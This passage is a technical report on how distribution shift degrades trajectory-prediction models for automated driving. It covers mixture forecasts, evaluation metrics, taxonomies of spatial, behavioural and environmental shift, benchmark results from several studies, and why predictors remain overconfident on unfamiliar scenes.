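# Distribution shift in trajectory prediction for automated driving: unexpected places, unexpected behaviour, unfamiliar surroundings

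## What does a trajectory predictor do, and how is it trained and scored?

Trajectory prediction, or motion forecasting, estimates where the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around an automated vehicle will be over the next few seconds. The vehicle needs these estimates because it must choose a path and a speed before the others have moved. The prediction model, or predictor, learns from recordings of real traffic, so its forecasts are most reliable on roads that resemble the recordings. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model operates and those in its training data. A new city, snow, a pedestrian on a motorway or a driver who runs a red light can each cause one.

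### From sensors to a plan

An automated vehicle (the "ego vehicle") is about to drive straight through a junction. A hatchback approaches from the opposite side in a lane marked for both going straight and turning left. The two cars will pass each other if the hatchback goes straight, but it will cut across the ego vehicle's path if it turns left.

An automated vehicle first records its surroundings with sensors. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a full set of six cameras, five radars and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Perception software draws a box around the hatchback in each frame and links the boxes over time into a track, a list of its recent positions, headings and speeds. A high-definition map adds fixed features such as lane centre lines, crosswalks and stop lines. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad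 and colleagues, 2025) reports that systems usually keep only the 50 to 100 metres of map around the vehicle. The predictor takes the tracks and the map and returns forecasts. The planner, which chooses the ego vehicle's path and speed, uses those forecasts to rule out paths that could end in a collision.

Most research on predictors studies the forecasting step in isolation. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) object in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* that the usual benchmarks assume perfect tracks, whereas on the road, errors from sensors and tracking software carry over into the forecast and then into the plan.

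### Several futures, each with a probability

The predictor takes a few seconds of past positions for every tracked road user, plus the map, and returns a small set of future paths for each road user of interest. In the benchmark that Waymo, a robotaxi company, runs on its own recordings, the predictor receives one second of history and must predict the next eight seconds. It may return six paths, with a likelihood for each, as *MotionLM* (2023) describes.

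One path would not do, because nobody outside the hatchback can observe what its driver intends. Varadarajan, Hefny and colleagues (2021), in *MultiPath++*, give this as the reason why a predictor has to represent several distinct outcomes. Each alternative future is a mode of the forecast. The common way to write such a forecast down is a Gaussian mixture, and Chai, Sapp and colleagues (2019), in *MultiPath*, state it in a form that simplifies to

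$$p(\mathbf{s}\mid\mathbf{x})=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(\mathbf{x})\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{N}\big(s_t\mid\mu_t^k(\mathbf{x}),\,\Sigma_t^k(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is everything the predictor receives, namely the tracks, the map and the traffic lights. The future path $\mathbf{s}$ is a sequence of positions $s_1$ to $s_T$, one per time step. There are $K$ modes. Mode $k$ has probability $\pi_k$, and these probabilities add up to one. Within a mode, $\mathcal{N}$ is a two-dimensional bell curve. Its centre $\mu_t^k$ is the most likely position at time $t$, and its covariance $\Sigma_t^k$ gives the size and tilt of the ellipse around that centre in which the road user will probably be.

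For the hatchback, $\pi_k$ covers the choice between going straight on and turning left, which Chai and colleagues call intent uncertainty. The ellipses cover how the driver carries out that choice, for example faster or slower, or with a tighter or wider turn, which they call control uncertainty. In their model, the centres start from fixed template paths that a clustering algorithm extracts from the training data, and the network shifts each template to fit the scene. They also assume that, given the mode, the errors at different time steps are independent, so the formula multiplies over $t$ and the network can compute the whole forecast in one pass.

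Most predictors apply this to each road user separately. A combined forecast for everyone in the scene would account for how people react to each other, but its size grows exponentially with the number of road users, as Varadarajan and colleagues note. Waymo runs a separate challenge in which each of the six answers must be a joint future for two interacting road users.

### Learning from recorded drives

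Nobody has to write down the right answer for a training example. The software cuts a recording at some moment, feeds the part before the cut to the network and uses the part after it as the answer. Training then adjusts the network's weights so that the recorded futures become as probable as possible under the forecasts. This is maximum likelihood, and Chai and colleagues implement it by minimising

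$$\ell(\theta)=-\sum_{n}\Big[\log\pi_{\hat{k}_n}(\mathbf{x}^n)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\mathcal{N}\big(\hat{s}^n_t\mid\mu_t^{\hat{k}_n},\Sigma_t^{\hat{k}_n}\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ is the set of weights, $n$ runs over the recordings, $\hat{s}^n$ is the path that the road user really took, and $\hat{k}_n$ is the mode whose template lies closest to that path. Each recording therefore does two things. It raises the probability of one mode at the expense of the others, and it pulls that mode's centres and ellipses towards the recorded path. The remaining modes learn nothing about their shape from it.

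This matters because each recording contains only one future. If the hatchback went straight, the recording doesn't show the left turn that was just as possible a second earlier. The network can learn sensible probabilities for the two only from many similar junctions, some where the car turned and some where it did not. When the training data has few similar scenes, those probabilities are based on very little evidence.

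Chai and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial three-way junction where cars took the left, middle and right paths with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Their mixture with three templates recovered the probabilities and the spread. A network limited to a single path produced the average of all the paths, with an ellipse that grew as the paths diverged. A network with five free paths and no templates used only one or two of them, a failure known as mode collapse. The junction followed the mixture's assumptions, so the test shows that the method works when those assumptions hold but provides little evidence about real traffic.

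### The recordings

Three public datasets recur throughout the literature.

| Dataset | Place of recording | Recordings | Total time | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Motion | Six US cities | About 104,000 of 20 s | 574 h | 8 s |
| Argoverse 2 Motion Forecasting | Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, Washington D.C. | 250,000 of 11 s | 763 h | 6 s |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 1,000 of 20 s | 5.5 h | 6 s |

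*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) presents Waymo's dataset. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes recordings from Argo AI's test fleet. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls this second dataset a standard benchmark for the field. nuScenes is much smaller than either, but it includes left-hand traffic, and about 19% of its labelled frames show rain and 12% show night.

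None of the three datasets is a random sample of driving. On an ordinary drive most vehicles go straight at constant speed, so Ettinger and colleagues searched a far larger archive for merges, unprotected turns, and encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. Wilson and colleagues scored road users for unusual movement and difficult surroundings and kept those with high scores. This selection makes the datasets harder to predict than everyday traffic. On Waymo's data, a rule that extends each vehicle's current velocity for eight seconds is off by 11.0 metres on average. A fairly simple neural network is off by 1.34 metres, though it had six attempts and the rule only one.

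Much of the network's accuracy comes from the map. Without the map, traffic lights or interactions between road users, its average error for vehicles was 2.63 metres. Adding only the map reduced this to 1.54 metres.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The uncertainty about the hatchback is aleatoric because it comes from people choosing differently in the same situation. With a million more recordings of that junction, we could estimate the share of drivers who turn left more precisely, but we still would not know what this driver is about to do.

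Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data, so more recordings reduce it. To explain why they recorded in six cities, Wilson and colleagues note that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in wintertime Detroit. A predictor trained on the Detroit recordings would have few examples of a moped weaving through a queue of cars. Its forecast for such a moped in Miami would be uncertain even if every moped rider there behaved identically.

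The mixture formula can represent aleatoric uncertainty through the mode probabilities and the ellipses, but it has no term for how far $\mathbf{x}$ lies from the training data. The network returns probabilities that add up to one for any input, which is one way a forecast can be confident and wrong.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the hatchback turns left, and the predictor had given a 90% probability to going straight on and 10% to turning left. The table shows the hatchback's true position and the forecasts over three seconds. Positions are in metres from where the hatchback started, with the distance forwards first and the distance to its left second. The distance from the true position is beside each forecast.

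| Time | True position | Straight on (90%) | Error | Left turn (10%) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (4.2, 0.6) | (5, 0) | 1.0 | (3.9, 0.2) | 0.5 |
| 2 s | (7.6, 3.2) | (10, 0) | 4.0 | (7.0, 2.4) | 1.0 |
| 3 s | (9.0, 8.0) | (15, 0) | 10.0 | (8.1, 6.8) | 1.5 |

The average error is 5.0 metres for the straight path and 1.0 for the turn. The minimum average displacement error, minADE, keeps only the smallest of these averages, so it is 1.0 metre. The minimum final displacement error, minFDE, does the same with the last moment alone and comes to 1.5 metres. In symbols, with $\hat{s}_t$ the true position and $s_t^k$ the forecast of mode $k$,

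$$\text{minADE}=\min_k\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\hat{s}_t-s_t^k\rVert,\qquad\text{minFDE}=\min_k\lVert\hat{s}_T-s_T^k\rVert$$

Both scores are good, even though the forecast gave 90% to the wrong future. Chai and colleagues defend the minimum, arguing that a predictor should not be penalised for a reasonable alternative that did not happen. That is fair, but the closest path is known only afterwards, and a planner has to act before then. The closest path can also be much more accurate than the one rated most likely. When BANet won the 2022 Argoverse 2 challenge, its minFDE was 1.36 metres over six paths, while its single most likely path ended 4.61 metres from the truth. Ettinger and colleagues also found that minADE keeps improving as more paths are allowed, whether or not the probabilities are accurate.

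Other metrics fill some of the gaps:

- Miss rate is the share of cases in which no forecast path ends near the true one. Argoverse 2 draws the line at 2.0 metres, so the hatchback counts as a hit. Waymo's limits vary with speed and time, and differ for errors along the road and across it.
- Brier-FDE adds a penalty of $(1-p)^2$ to minFDE, where $p$ is the probability of the closest path. The hatchback forecast scores 1.5 + 0.81 = 2.31. With the two probabilities swapped it would score 1.51. The penalty can never exceed 1, however misplaced the confidence.
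- Collision rate is the share of scenes in which a forecast path runs into another road user. Definitions vary: Ettinger and colleagues check the most probable forecast for overlapping boxes, while Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, count a forecast that comes within 0.25 metres of another road user's true path.
- Negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast assigned to the true path. It has no ceiling.

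Of these measures, negative log-likelihood penalises misplaced confidence most heavily, because it also depends on the width of the ellipses. In one dimension, ignoring a constant term, an error of 3 metres gives a penalty of about 17 if the forecast's standard deviation was half a metre, and 1.6 if it was 3 metres.

Different metrics can rank the same models differently. On a random split of Waymo scenes, Navarro and colleagues compared Wayformer, a large modern predictor, with a small baseline that received neither the map nor the other road users as input. Wayformer had a lower minFDE (2.3 metres against 10.7) but a higher collision rate (6.1% against 4.6%).

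### What an average hides

Leaderboards report these scores as averages over thousands of scenes. A predictor with an error of 0.5 metres in 99% of scenes and 10 metres in the other 1% has a mean error of 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.595 metres. It would rank above a predictor that is off by 0.6 metres in every scene. The straight-on forecast for the turning hatchback ended 10 metres from the car, and in a test set the size of Argoverse 2's, with about 25,000 scenes, the first predictor would make an error that large about 250 times.

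Such failures do raise the miss rate, but only by one percentage point, on a benchmark where the 2022 winner already missed 19% of the time. Ettinger and colleagues partly address this with mean average precision, a score they compute separately for eight path shapes and then average, so that rare U-turns count as much as driving straight. Failures that are rare for other reasons, such as those involving a pedestrian in an odd place, still barely affect the score for their path shape.

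Mining for difficult scenes helps too, and Wilson and colleagues say they want safety in tail events rather than good averages on "easy miles". But they split their scenes at random into training and test sets, so the test scenes are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same cities and selection process as the training scenes. When Navarro and colleagues split Waymo scenes at random, average minFDE across five models was only 0.6% higher on the final test scenes than on the validation scenes.

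## In what ways can the road differ from the training data, and how much does each cost?

Unlike the test scenes in a random split, scenes on real roads may not resemble those in the training set. Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024) point out in *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* that training and test data rarely come from the same distribution in practice. The vehicle may meet scenes that the recordings lack, or familiar scenes in which people act differently. It helps to distinguish these two cases because they need different remedies.

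### Which scenes occur, and what people do in them

Let $\mathbf{x}$ again stand for everything the predictor receives, and $\mathbf{s}$ for the path that the road user then takes. The joint probability of a scene and the path that follows it is a product of two factors:

$$p(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{s})=p(\mathbf{x})\;p(\mathbf{s}\mid\mathbf{x})$$

The factor $p(\mathbf{x})$ is how often each scene occurs, and $p(\mathbf{s}\mid\mathbf{x})$ is what people do in that scene. The predictor tries to learn the second factor.

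In a covariate shift, $p(\mathbf{x})$ changes but $p(\mathbf{s}\mid\mathbf{x})$ stays the same. Suppose a predictor's average error is 1 metre in ordinary scenes and 6 metres at junctions like the one where the hatchback might turn left. If such junctions make up 1% of the training scenes, the overall error is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 6 = 1.05 metres. In a suburb where they make up 10% of scenes, the overall error is 1.5 metres, even though drivers behave as they did in the training data. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025), which deals mainly with traffic signals, treats covariate shift as a shortage of data that more recordings can fix, where they can be obtained. That is plausible for the hatchback, since a few thousand more recordings of such junctions should reduce the 6-metre error.

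In a conditional shift, which much of the machine-learning literature calls concept shift, $p(\mathbf{s}\mid\mathbf{x})$ changes. For example, a predictor might learn from its training data that 90% of drivers at the hatchback's junction go straight on, while in another town half of the drivers in the same position turn left. In that town, the average penalty for the mode probabilities, $-\log\pi$, rises from 0.33 to 1.20, whereas a predictor with the correct local probabilities would score 0.69. The minADE might hardly move, because it does not depend on the probabilities. More recordings from the first town would not help, since drivers there go straight on 90% of the time.

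When a scene is wholly absent from training, covariate shift and concept shift can't be told apart. Chen and Xia (2025) explain why in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*. If a scene has probability zero in the training data, $p_{\text{train}}(\mathbf{s}\mid\mathbf{x})$ can take any value there without contradicting the data. Whether people now behave differently in that scene is therefore undefined, because there is no training behaviour to compare with. The predictor's forecast there rests entirely on what it learned from other scenes.

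Chen and Xia repair the definition by comparing pairs of scenes. They match the new scenes to the training scenes so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible (apart from a small smoothing term), then measure how far apart the outcomes are within each pair:

$$S=\mathbb{E}_{(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}')\sim\gamma^*}\Big[W_1\big(p_{\text{train}}(\cdot\mid\mathbf{x}),\;p_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid\mathbf{x}')\big)\Big]$$

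Here $\gamma^*$ is the matching, and $W_1$ is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution of outcomes into the other. With this definition, the error in the new conditions is at most the old error plus a term for each kind of shift. The result depends on a measure of distance between scenes, and there is no obvious one for traffic. For example, a measure could place a pedestrian on a motorway closer to a pedestrian on a pavement or to a slow motorcycle on a motorway, and the two choices could give very different values of $S$.

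Whether a shift is covariate or conditional also depends on what $\mathbf{x}$ contains. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night, when contrast and brightness are different. A predictor that receives only tracks and a map has no input that indicates darkness. If people drive more slowly at night, the same $\mathbf{x}$ leads to different futures, which is a conditional shift. Adding the light level to the input makes the shift covariate again.

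### Spatial, behavioural and environmental shift

Engineers tend to sort shifts by what is visibly different about the road. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) introduces its detector of unfamiliar scenes by dividing shifts into spatial, behavioural and environmental ones.

| Shift | Vehicle | Pedestrian | Factor that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial: a road user in a position or pose that the training data hardly contain | A car standing sideways across a motorway lane | A person walking in a motorway lane | $p(\mathbf{x})$, sometimes to the point where training has no such scene |
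| Behavioural: road users move differently from people in similar training scenes | A driver goes through a red light | A person stops halfway across the road to tie a shoe | $p(\mathbf{s}\mid\mathbf{x})$ |
| Environmental: the surroundings differ from those in training | A car on a roundabout, when the training cities had none | A person crossing a snow-covered street at night | $p(\mathbf{x})$, and also $p(\mathbf{s}\mid\mathbf{x})$ where habits differ or the input leaves out the condition |

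In this report, "spatial" refers only to a road user in an unexpected place. Some researchers use the word for a move to a new city, which counts here as environmental.

A single driver running a red light is not in itself a distribution shift. If one driver in a thousand did so in the training data and one in a thousand does so now, neither factor has changed, and the vehicle has met a rare event from the distribution it trained on. If the rate rises to one in fifty, that is a behavioural shift. People also apply the term to single events, because in both cases the vehicle's forecast gave almost no probability to what the other driver did.

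### Cases that fall under several headings

A shift is spatial if the road user is in an unusual place at the moment of the forecast, and behavioural if they move in an unusual way after it. The same crossing can produce both. Suppose a woman is standing on the kerb in the middle of a block, between two parked cars. The training data contain thousands of people standing on kerbs, and most of them stay there, so if she steps out, the shift is behavioural. A second later she is in the traffic lane, 60 metres from the nearest crosswalk, and the predictor makes a new forecast. The shift is now spatial because her position is unusual, though her next movement, walking on to the other side, may be entirely ordinary.

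A new city can differ in its roads, which changes $p(\mathbf{x})$, and in how people drive, which changes $p(\mathbf{s}\mid\mathbf{x})$. One could separate the two effects by comparing prediction error only on scenes that both cities share, such as four-way stops with the same lanes and similar traffic. Higher error on those scenes in the new city would suggest that people drive differently there. The remaining scenes have no counterpart in the old city, and Chen and Xia's argument implies that one cannot tell how much of the error on them comes from unfamiliar roads and how much from unfamiliar driving.

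Snow that hides the lane lines can cause several kinds of shift at once. The high-definition map still contains the lines, so that part of the input does not change, but drivers cannot see them and follow the ruts left by earlier cars, which may run between two lanes. For a predictor without a weather input, this is a conditional shift. Snow can also make the input tracks noisier, which changes $p(\mathbf{x})$, and if it blocks the pavement, pedestrians may walk in the road, which is a spatial shift.

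The overlap is unavoidable because "environmental" describes a cause, while "spatial" and "behavioural" describe what road users do. Both snow and a new city count as environmental here. For choosing a remedy, it is more useful to know whether the shift is covariate or conditional than which of these categories it belongs to. More recordings of the same kind can help with a covariate shift, but a conditional shift needs recordings from the new conditions or an input that distinguishes them from the old ones.

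### Other ways to sort the unusual

Another line of research starts from "corner cases", the unusual situations that a vehicle has to handle. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) summarises the existing taxonomies as ranging from changes in sensors or appearance, through unusual objects, to rare scenes and dangerous interactions. Much of that range concerns cameras and object recognition. *Space, Time, and Interaction* (Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues, 2022) presents a taxonomy specifically for trajectories and defines a corner case as a "highly relevant but mostly very rare and anomalous trajectory".

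Their grid has 31 categories. The columns give the data needed to recognise a case: the path of the road user who caused it, the paths of others, the surroundings, or all of these. The rows give the cause, such as the road user's perception, decisions, appetite for risk, vehicle or knowledge. A driver who takes someone else's right of way can appear in several rows, because the driver may have overlooked the sign, acted on purpose, or had a broken windscreen or an obstructed view.

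These cases look alike to an approaching automated vehicle until the other car is in the junction. Rösch and colleagues acknowledge that a recorded path often does not reveal its cause, and that many cases have several causes. If low winter sun blinds a driver, for example, one could blame the light, the driver's eyesight or the driver's decision not to slow down, and they recommend assigning more than one category. The rows are therefore better suited to investigating an accident than to forecasting one.

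The columns are more useful for prediction because they show what information a vehicle would need. A burst tyre can be detected from the vehicle's own acceleration, but a predictor needs the state of the traffic light to recognise a red-light violation, because the car's path looks the same as that of a car with a green light.

A corner case must also be relevant to a vehicle, whereas a distribution shift need not be, so many shifts are harmless. The pedestrian who stops to tie her shoe, an example from Rösch and colleagues, counts as a corner case only if a vehicle is close enough for it to matter. A corner case can also be in-distribution. In 13 hours of recordings from a junction in Braunschweig, Rösch and colleagues found several U-turns despite a sign that forbids turning, and a predictor trained on data from that junction would have examples of them. The grid also includes recording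 errors, such as failed tracking or a priority sign missing from the dataset, where the data look strange although the traffic was normal.

*Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting* (2021) classifies the hidden variables associated with people's movement, rather than the shifts themselves, as invariant variables, style confounders or spurious features. For example, a car's inability to move sideways is invariant, while the gap that drivers accept when merging is a matter of local style. A spurious feature correlates with a certain movement in the training data but does not influence it. The method trains the predictor on several locations at once and penalises it for relying on patterns that do not hold across them.

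### Deleting the road users who do not matter

Spurious features are relatively easy to test for. Hagenus and colleagues distinguish two general ways to test robustness. One is to score the predictor on a selected subset of the recordings, and the other is to alter the recordings and score it on the altered versions. Altering the recordings gives more control but can produce scenes that would never occur.

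Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, altered scenes by deleting road users. This is a fair test only if the ego vehicle would have had no reason to drive differently without them, so five labellers watched each 20-second recording in Waymo's validation set and marked every road user who influenced the ego vehicle's driving. A road user counted as causal if at least one labeller marked it, and labellers were told to include any they were unsure about. On average, 13% of the road users in a scene were causal. Causal road users were on average 28 metres from the ego vehicle, compared with 49 metres for road users overall.

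The labels have some weaknesses. Of the road users labelled causal, 24% were picked by only one of the five labellers, so people disagree about which road users influence the ego vehicle. In a queue of five cars, the labellers had to mark only the car directly ahead, although braking at the front of the queue would eventually affect the ego vehicle too. Because the labels concern the ego vehicle, the predictors had to forecast its path, as a stand-in for the real task of forecasting other road users' paths.

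Roelofs and colleagues then deleted all the non-causal road users and reran six trained versions of three predictors. If the labels are right, this is a pure covariate shift, because the scene changes but the path the vehicle took remains the correct answer.

The reported change in minADE when irrelevant road users are removed, 25% to 38%, is the average size of the change per scene, counting both rises and falls. For MultiPath++, the forecast improved in 43% of scenes, and mean minADE rose by 5%, from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. Across the six versions, the mean rose by between about 2% and 8%. The error hardly changed in most scenes, but in a small share it changed by more than a metre, and occasionally by as much as eight. In one such scene, the ego vehicle had turned right, but the forecast no longer included a right turn once the irrelevant road users were removed.

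Deleting more non-causal road users changed minADE more. Averaged over the models, deleting all of them changed it by 0.131 metres per scene, while deleting only as many as there were causal road users changed it by 0.051 metres. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that nearly empty scenes are rare in training, so the deletions make the scene unfamiliar. They also found forecasts that did not follow the road layout after the deletions, which suggests that the predictors had been relying on the other vehicles instead of the map to locate the road.

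Changes to training can reduce this sensitivity. When Roelofs and colleagues dropped stationary road users with a probability of 10% during training, the average change for one version of MultiPath++ fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres. Its error on unaltered scenes also fell, from 0.900 to 0.819 metres. More training data also made the predictors less sensitive.

### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

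Real scenes often differ from the training data in a milder way, by combining familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. In *LongComp*, Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) measured how much such combinations worsen predictions. They describe each road user to be forecast using two contexts. The "ego" context covers that road user's own circumstances (not the automated vehicle's), including speed, curvature, lane and distance to stop signs. The social context covers who is nearby, in which direction and how fast they are closing in. A clustering algorithm sorts each type of context into 11 groups, using only the history available to a predictor.

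In the closed-world test, each test case combines two contexts that both occur in training, but never together for the same road user. For instance, training might include drivers who approach a stop sign fast and drivers with a cyclist alongside, but no driver in both situations. In the open-world test, at least one of the two contexts never occurs in training.

Stoler and colleagues tested a simple filter that extends the current motion, and withheld the groups where its errors were largest. By that measure, both test sets were about 20% harder than their validation sets. Stoler and colleagues then trained a small version of MTR, a widely used transformer predictor, on some of Waymo's data. They averaged the scores over levels of difficulty so that easy cases would not dominate the result.

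| Setting | minFDE, familiar combinations | minFDE, unseen combinations | Rise in minFDE | Mean rise over three error measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed world | 4.63 m | 4.99 m | 7.8% | 5.0% |
| Open world | 4.33 m | 5.15 m | 19.0% | 14.7% |

The two test sets were harder by a similar amount, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain why the open-world loss is almost three times as large. The missing contexts seem to account for most of the difference, which is a good reason to treat absent scenes separately from rare ones.

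Stoler and colleagues also tried to reduce this loss of accuracy. They added small network modules, weighted differently for each pair of contexts, and an extra output that estimates how difficult the example is. They report that the gap fell to 2.8% in the closed world and 11.5% in the open world, but these figures compare the improved predictor on unseen combinations with the original predictor on familiar ones. The improved predictor's minFDE was 9.8% worse on unseen combinations than on familiar ones in the closed world, up from 7.8% for the original, and 17.1% worse in the open world, down from 19.0%. The additions made forecasts on unseen combinations about 3% more accurate, mostly by making the predictor better in general.

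### One set of recordings, split three ways

Each of these studies picked its own kind of shift and its own predictors, so their percentages are hard to compare. Navarro and colleagues tried to fix this with ControlledShifts, a benchmark that divides the same recordings in several ways and scores the same models on each. One function gives every scene a description, such as a count or a score. Another uses the descriptions to decide which scenes to withhold for testing. They applied this to about 45,000 Waymo scenes, with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for the final test. Besides a uniform random split, there are three versions:

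- Irrelevant road users: the test set consists of the scenes with the most road users whom the *Causal Agents* labellers had left unmarked.
- Riskier scenes: the test set consists of the scenes with the highest safety-relevance scores. Navarro and colleagues adapted the score from an earlier benchmark, SafeShift, and recalculated it from the ego vehicle's point of view.
- Road shapes: software turns each map into a network of connected points and computes a numerical fingerprint of its structure. It then groups the fingerprints into ten clusters, and the clusters that stand apart most clearly become the test set.

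One of the five models is a naive baseline that receives only the ego vehicle's track. The other four are transformers, ranging in size from AutoBot, with 1.5 million parameters, to a reduced version of MTR, with 27 million. The table shows how much higher minFDE was on the withheld scenes than on the validation scenes, and its last row gives the same comparison for the collision rate.

| Model | Uniform split | Irrelevant road users | Riskier scenes | Road shapes |
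|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive baseline | +1% | +12% | +3% | −5% |
| AutoBot | −1% | +27% | +21% | +37% |
| SceneTransformer | +1% | +23% | +8% | +17% |
| Wayformer | +1% | +21% | +11% | +8% |
| MTR | 0% | +21% | +11% | +8% |
| Mean | +1% | +21% | +11% | +13% |
| Mean change in collision rate | 0% | −22% | +26% | −5% |

The uniform split barely changed the distance errors, so the larger changes on the other splits come from the choice of test scenes. The means include the baseline, which most often had the smallest change. Without it, minFDE rises by about 23%, 13% and 17% on average.

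Of the three shifts, the riskier scenes had the smallest rise in minFDE but by far the largest rise in collision rate, from 4.9% to 6.0%, so minFDE alone would make them look like the mildest shift. This makes sense if other road users are close to the ego vehicle's path, because even a small error can make the forecast overlap with one of them. The reverse happened on the withheld road shapes. Those roads are mostly long, straight corridors with few crossing points, so a forecast can be wrong by several metres along the lane without a collision.

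A rise in error on the withheld scenes can mean that they are unfamiliar or that they are harder for any model. The naive baseline helps to distinguish the two. The number of other road users cannot directly affect its predictions, yet its error rose by 12% in the scenes with the most irrelevant road users. Part of the 21% therefore probably reflects how the ego vehicle moves in such scenes, for example in heavy city traffic. The evidence of a real shift is stronger for road shapes, because the baseline's error was slightly lower on the withheld roads, while all four transformers, which use the map, did worse on them.

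Navarro and colleagues also describe the scenes with many irrelevant road users inconsistently. In the method section, they write that they masked these road users out of the test scenes, as Roelofs and colleagues did, but in the appendix they describe the test scenes as densely populated with them. If they did mask them, the 21% partly reflects scenes that have suddenly become empty, and the drop in collisions may only mean that fewer road users were left to hit. If they did not, the 21% reflects crowding, which would call for a different remedy.

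### Quality and stability

Navarro and colleagues condense these results into two scores for each model. Both start from the ratio of a reference model's error to the model's own error, $\rho=m_{\text{ref}}/m_{\text{model}}$, so a value above 1 means that the model did better than the reference. For each of five error measures, they take the geometric mean of the ratios on familiar and on withheld scenes, and then average over the measures:

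$$r=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{m}\sqrt{\rho^{(m)}_{\text{familiar}}\;\rho^{(m)}_{\text{withheld}}}$$

The quality score uses the naive baseline as its reference, while the stability score uses the same model trained and tested on the uniform split. The final scores are averages over the three shifted versions.

On road shapes, for example, Wayformer's minFDE was 2.72 metres in familiar scenes and 2.93 in withheld ones, against 8.04 and 7.68 for the baseline. The ratios of the baseline's error to Wayformer's are 2.96 and 2.62, with a geometric mean of 2.78. Wayformer's quality over all five measures is only 2.02, mainly because it had no such advantage in miss rate and collided slightly more often than the baseline.

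Wayformer has the highest quality of the five models. The naive baseline, which had little accuracy to lose, is the most stable. AutoBot is the least stable, yet it has the lowest collision rate in every version. Its rate rose by 45% in the riskier scenes, to 3.2%, while the other transformers' rates were between 6.6% and 7.8%. Navarro and colleagues therefore warn against judging a model by its relative decline alone.

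The stability score can hide a decline on withheld scenes because its formula gives familiar scenes the same weight. Wayformer scores 1.03 on the riskier scenes, which implies that the shift improved its performance, although its minFDE rose by 11% and its collision rate by 27%. With the risky scenes withheld, the familiar ones were easier, and Wayformer's minFDE on them was 2.11 metres instead of 2.31 under the uniform split. That gain offset the loss on the withheld scenes.

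The benchmark is also narrow. It draws on one dataset, and Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per version, so differences of a few per cent between models may be due to chance. The withheld roads are simpler than the training roads, so the 13% does not indicate how a predictor trained on straight roads would perform at a complicated junction. No version tests a change in weather or a new city. Navarro and colleagues note that datasets of this kind rarely record the weather. However, the Shifts dataset, which De Vita and colleagues use, has both unseen cities and snow in its test set.

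Re-splitting the data has a more basic limit, because every training and test scene comes from the same fleet in the same six cities. It mostly changes $p(\mathbf{x})$. Withholding the scenes in which drivers took risks does not add drivers with different habits. None of the three versions singles out road users in unexpected places, such as the person in the motorway lane. Measuring how much these shifts worsen predictions requires recordings from elsewhere, or scenes deliberately staged or altered.

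## Why does a predictor stay confident when it is wrong?

The larger errors on withheld scenes would be less dangerous if the forecasts also became less certain there, because the planner could then slow down or leave more room. Wang and colleagues report that current predictors often overestimate uncertainty in familiar scenes and underestimate it in novel ones. The mode probabilities and the size of the ellipses around each path represent a forecast's confidence. Training fits both to the recorded traffic, so they don't necessarily adjust when the traffic changes.

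### Probabilities learned on other roads

Suppose that in the training data, 1 in 1,000 pedestrians standing on a kerb away from any junction stepped into the road within the next few seconds. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the predictor gives to crossing. Its average penalty over those scenes is

$$L(\pi)=-0.001\log\pi-0.999\log(1-\pi)$$

which is smallest at $\pi=0.001$. The same calculation works for any other frequency, so a well-trained predictor reproduces how often people did each thing in the recordings.

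The vehicle might then drive down a street with a busy bus stop on the far side, where 5% of such pedestrians cross. If the input does not include the bus stop, the forecast is still 0.1%, which is 50 times too low. This is a conditional shift, and it can affect a predictor that is perfectly calibrated on its training roads.

The training frequency is also unreliable when behaviour is rare. Hagenus and colleagues describe a "Curse of Rarity", in which driving data contain very little about rare events and collecting enough examples takes far more data. With 2,000 kerb scenes and a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the expected number of crossings is two, but there is a 14% chance that the data contain none. In that case the penalty keeps falling as $\pi$ approaches zero, and only early stopping or generalisation from similar scenes keeps the probability from reaching zero.

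### A future with no path

A planner can still check a path that has a low probability, but some forecasts contain no path at all for what the pedestrian does next. This can happen with CoverNet, an older predictor. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (Manas, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) builds on a version of CoverNet that clusters all the paths in the training data into a fixed set and treats forecasting as a choice among them. The probabilities of these paths add up to 100%, so a movement outside the set gets none. Manas and colleagues acknowledge that the nearest path in the set may be arbitrarily far from the true one.

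A predictor may give the crossing path too little probability or not produce it at all. Recalibration on local data can fix the first failure, for example by raising the probability from 0.1% to 5%, but rescaling probabilities cannot add a missing path. The minFDE is large when the path is missing, but it can be close to zero when the path is present with too little probability.

The first failure can turn into the second. A system that keeps only the six most probable of many candidate paths may discard the crossing, and the planner then receives a forecast in which the pedestrian never crosses.

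### Scores that grow away from the data

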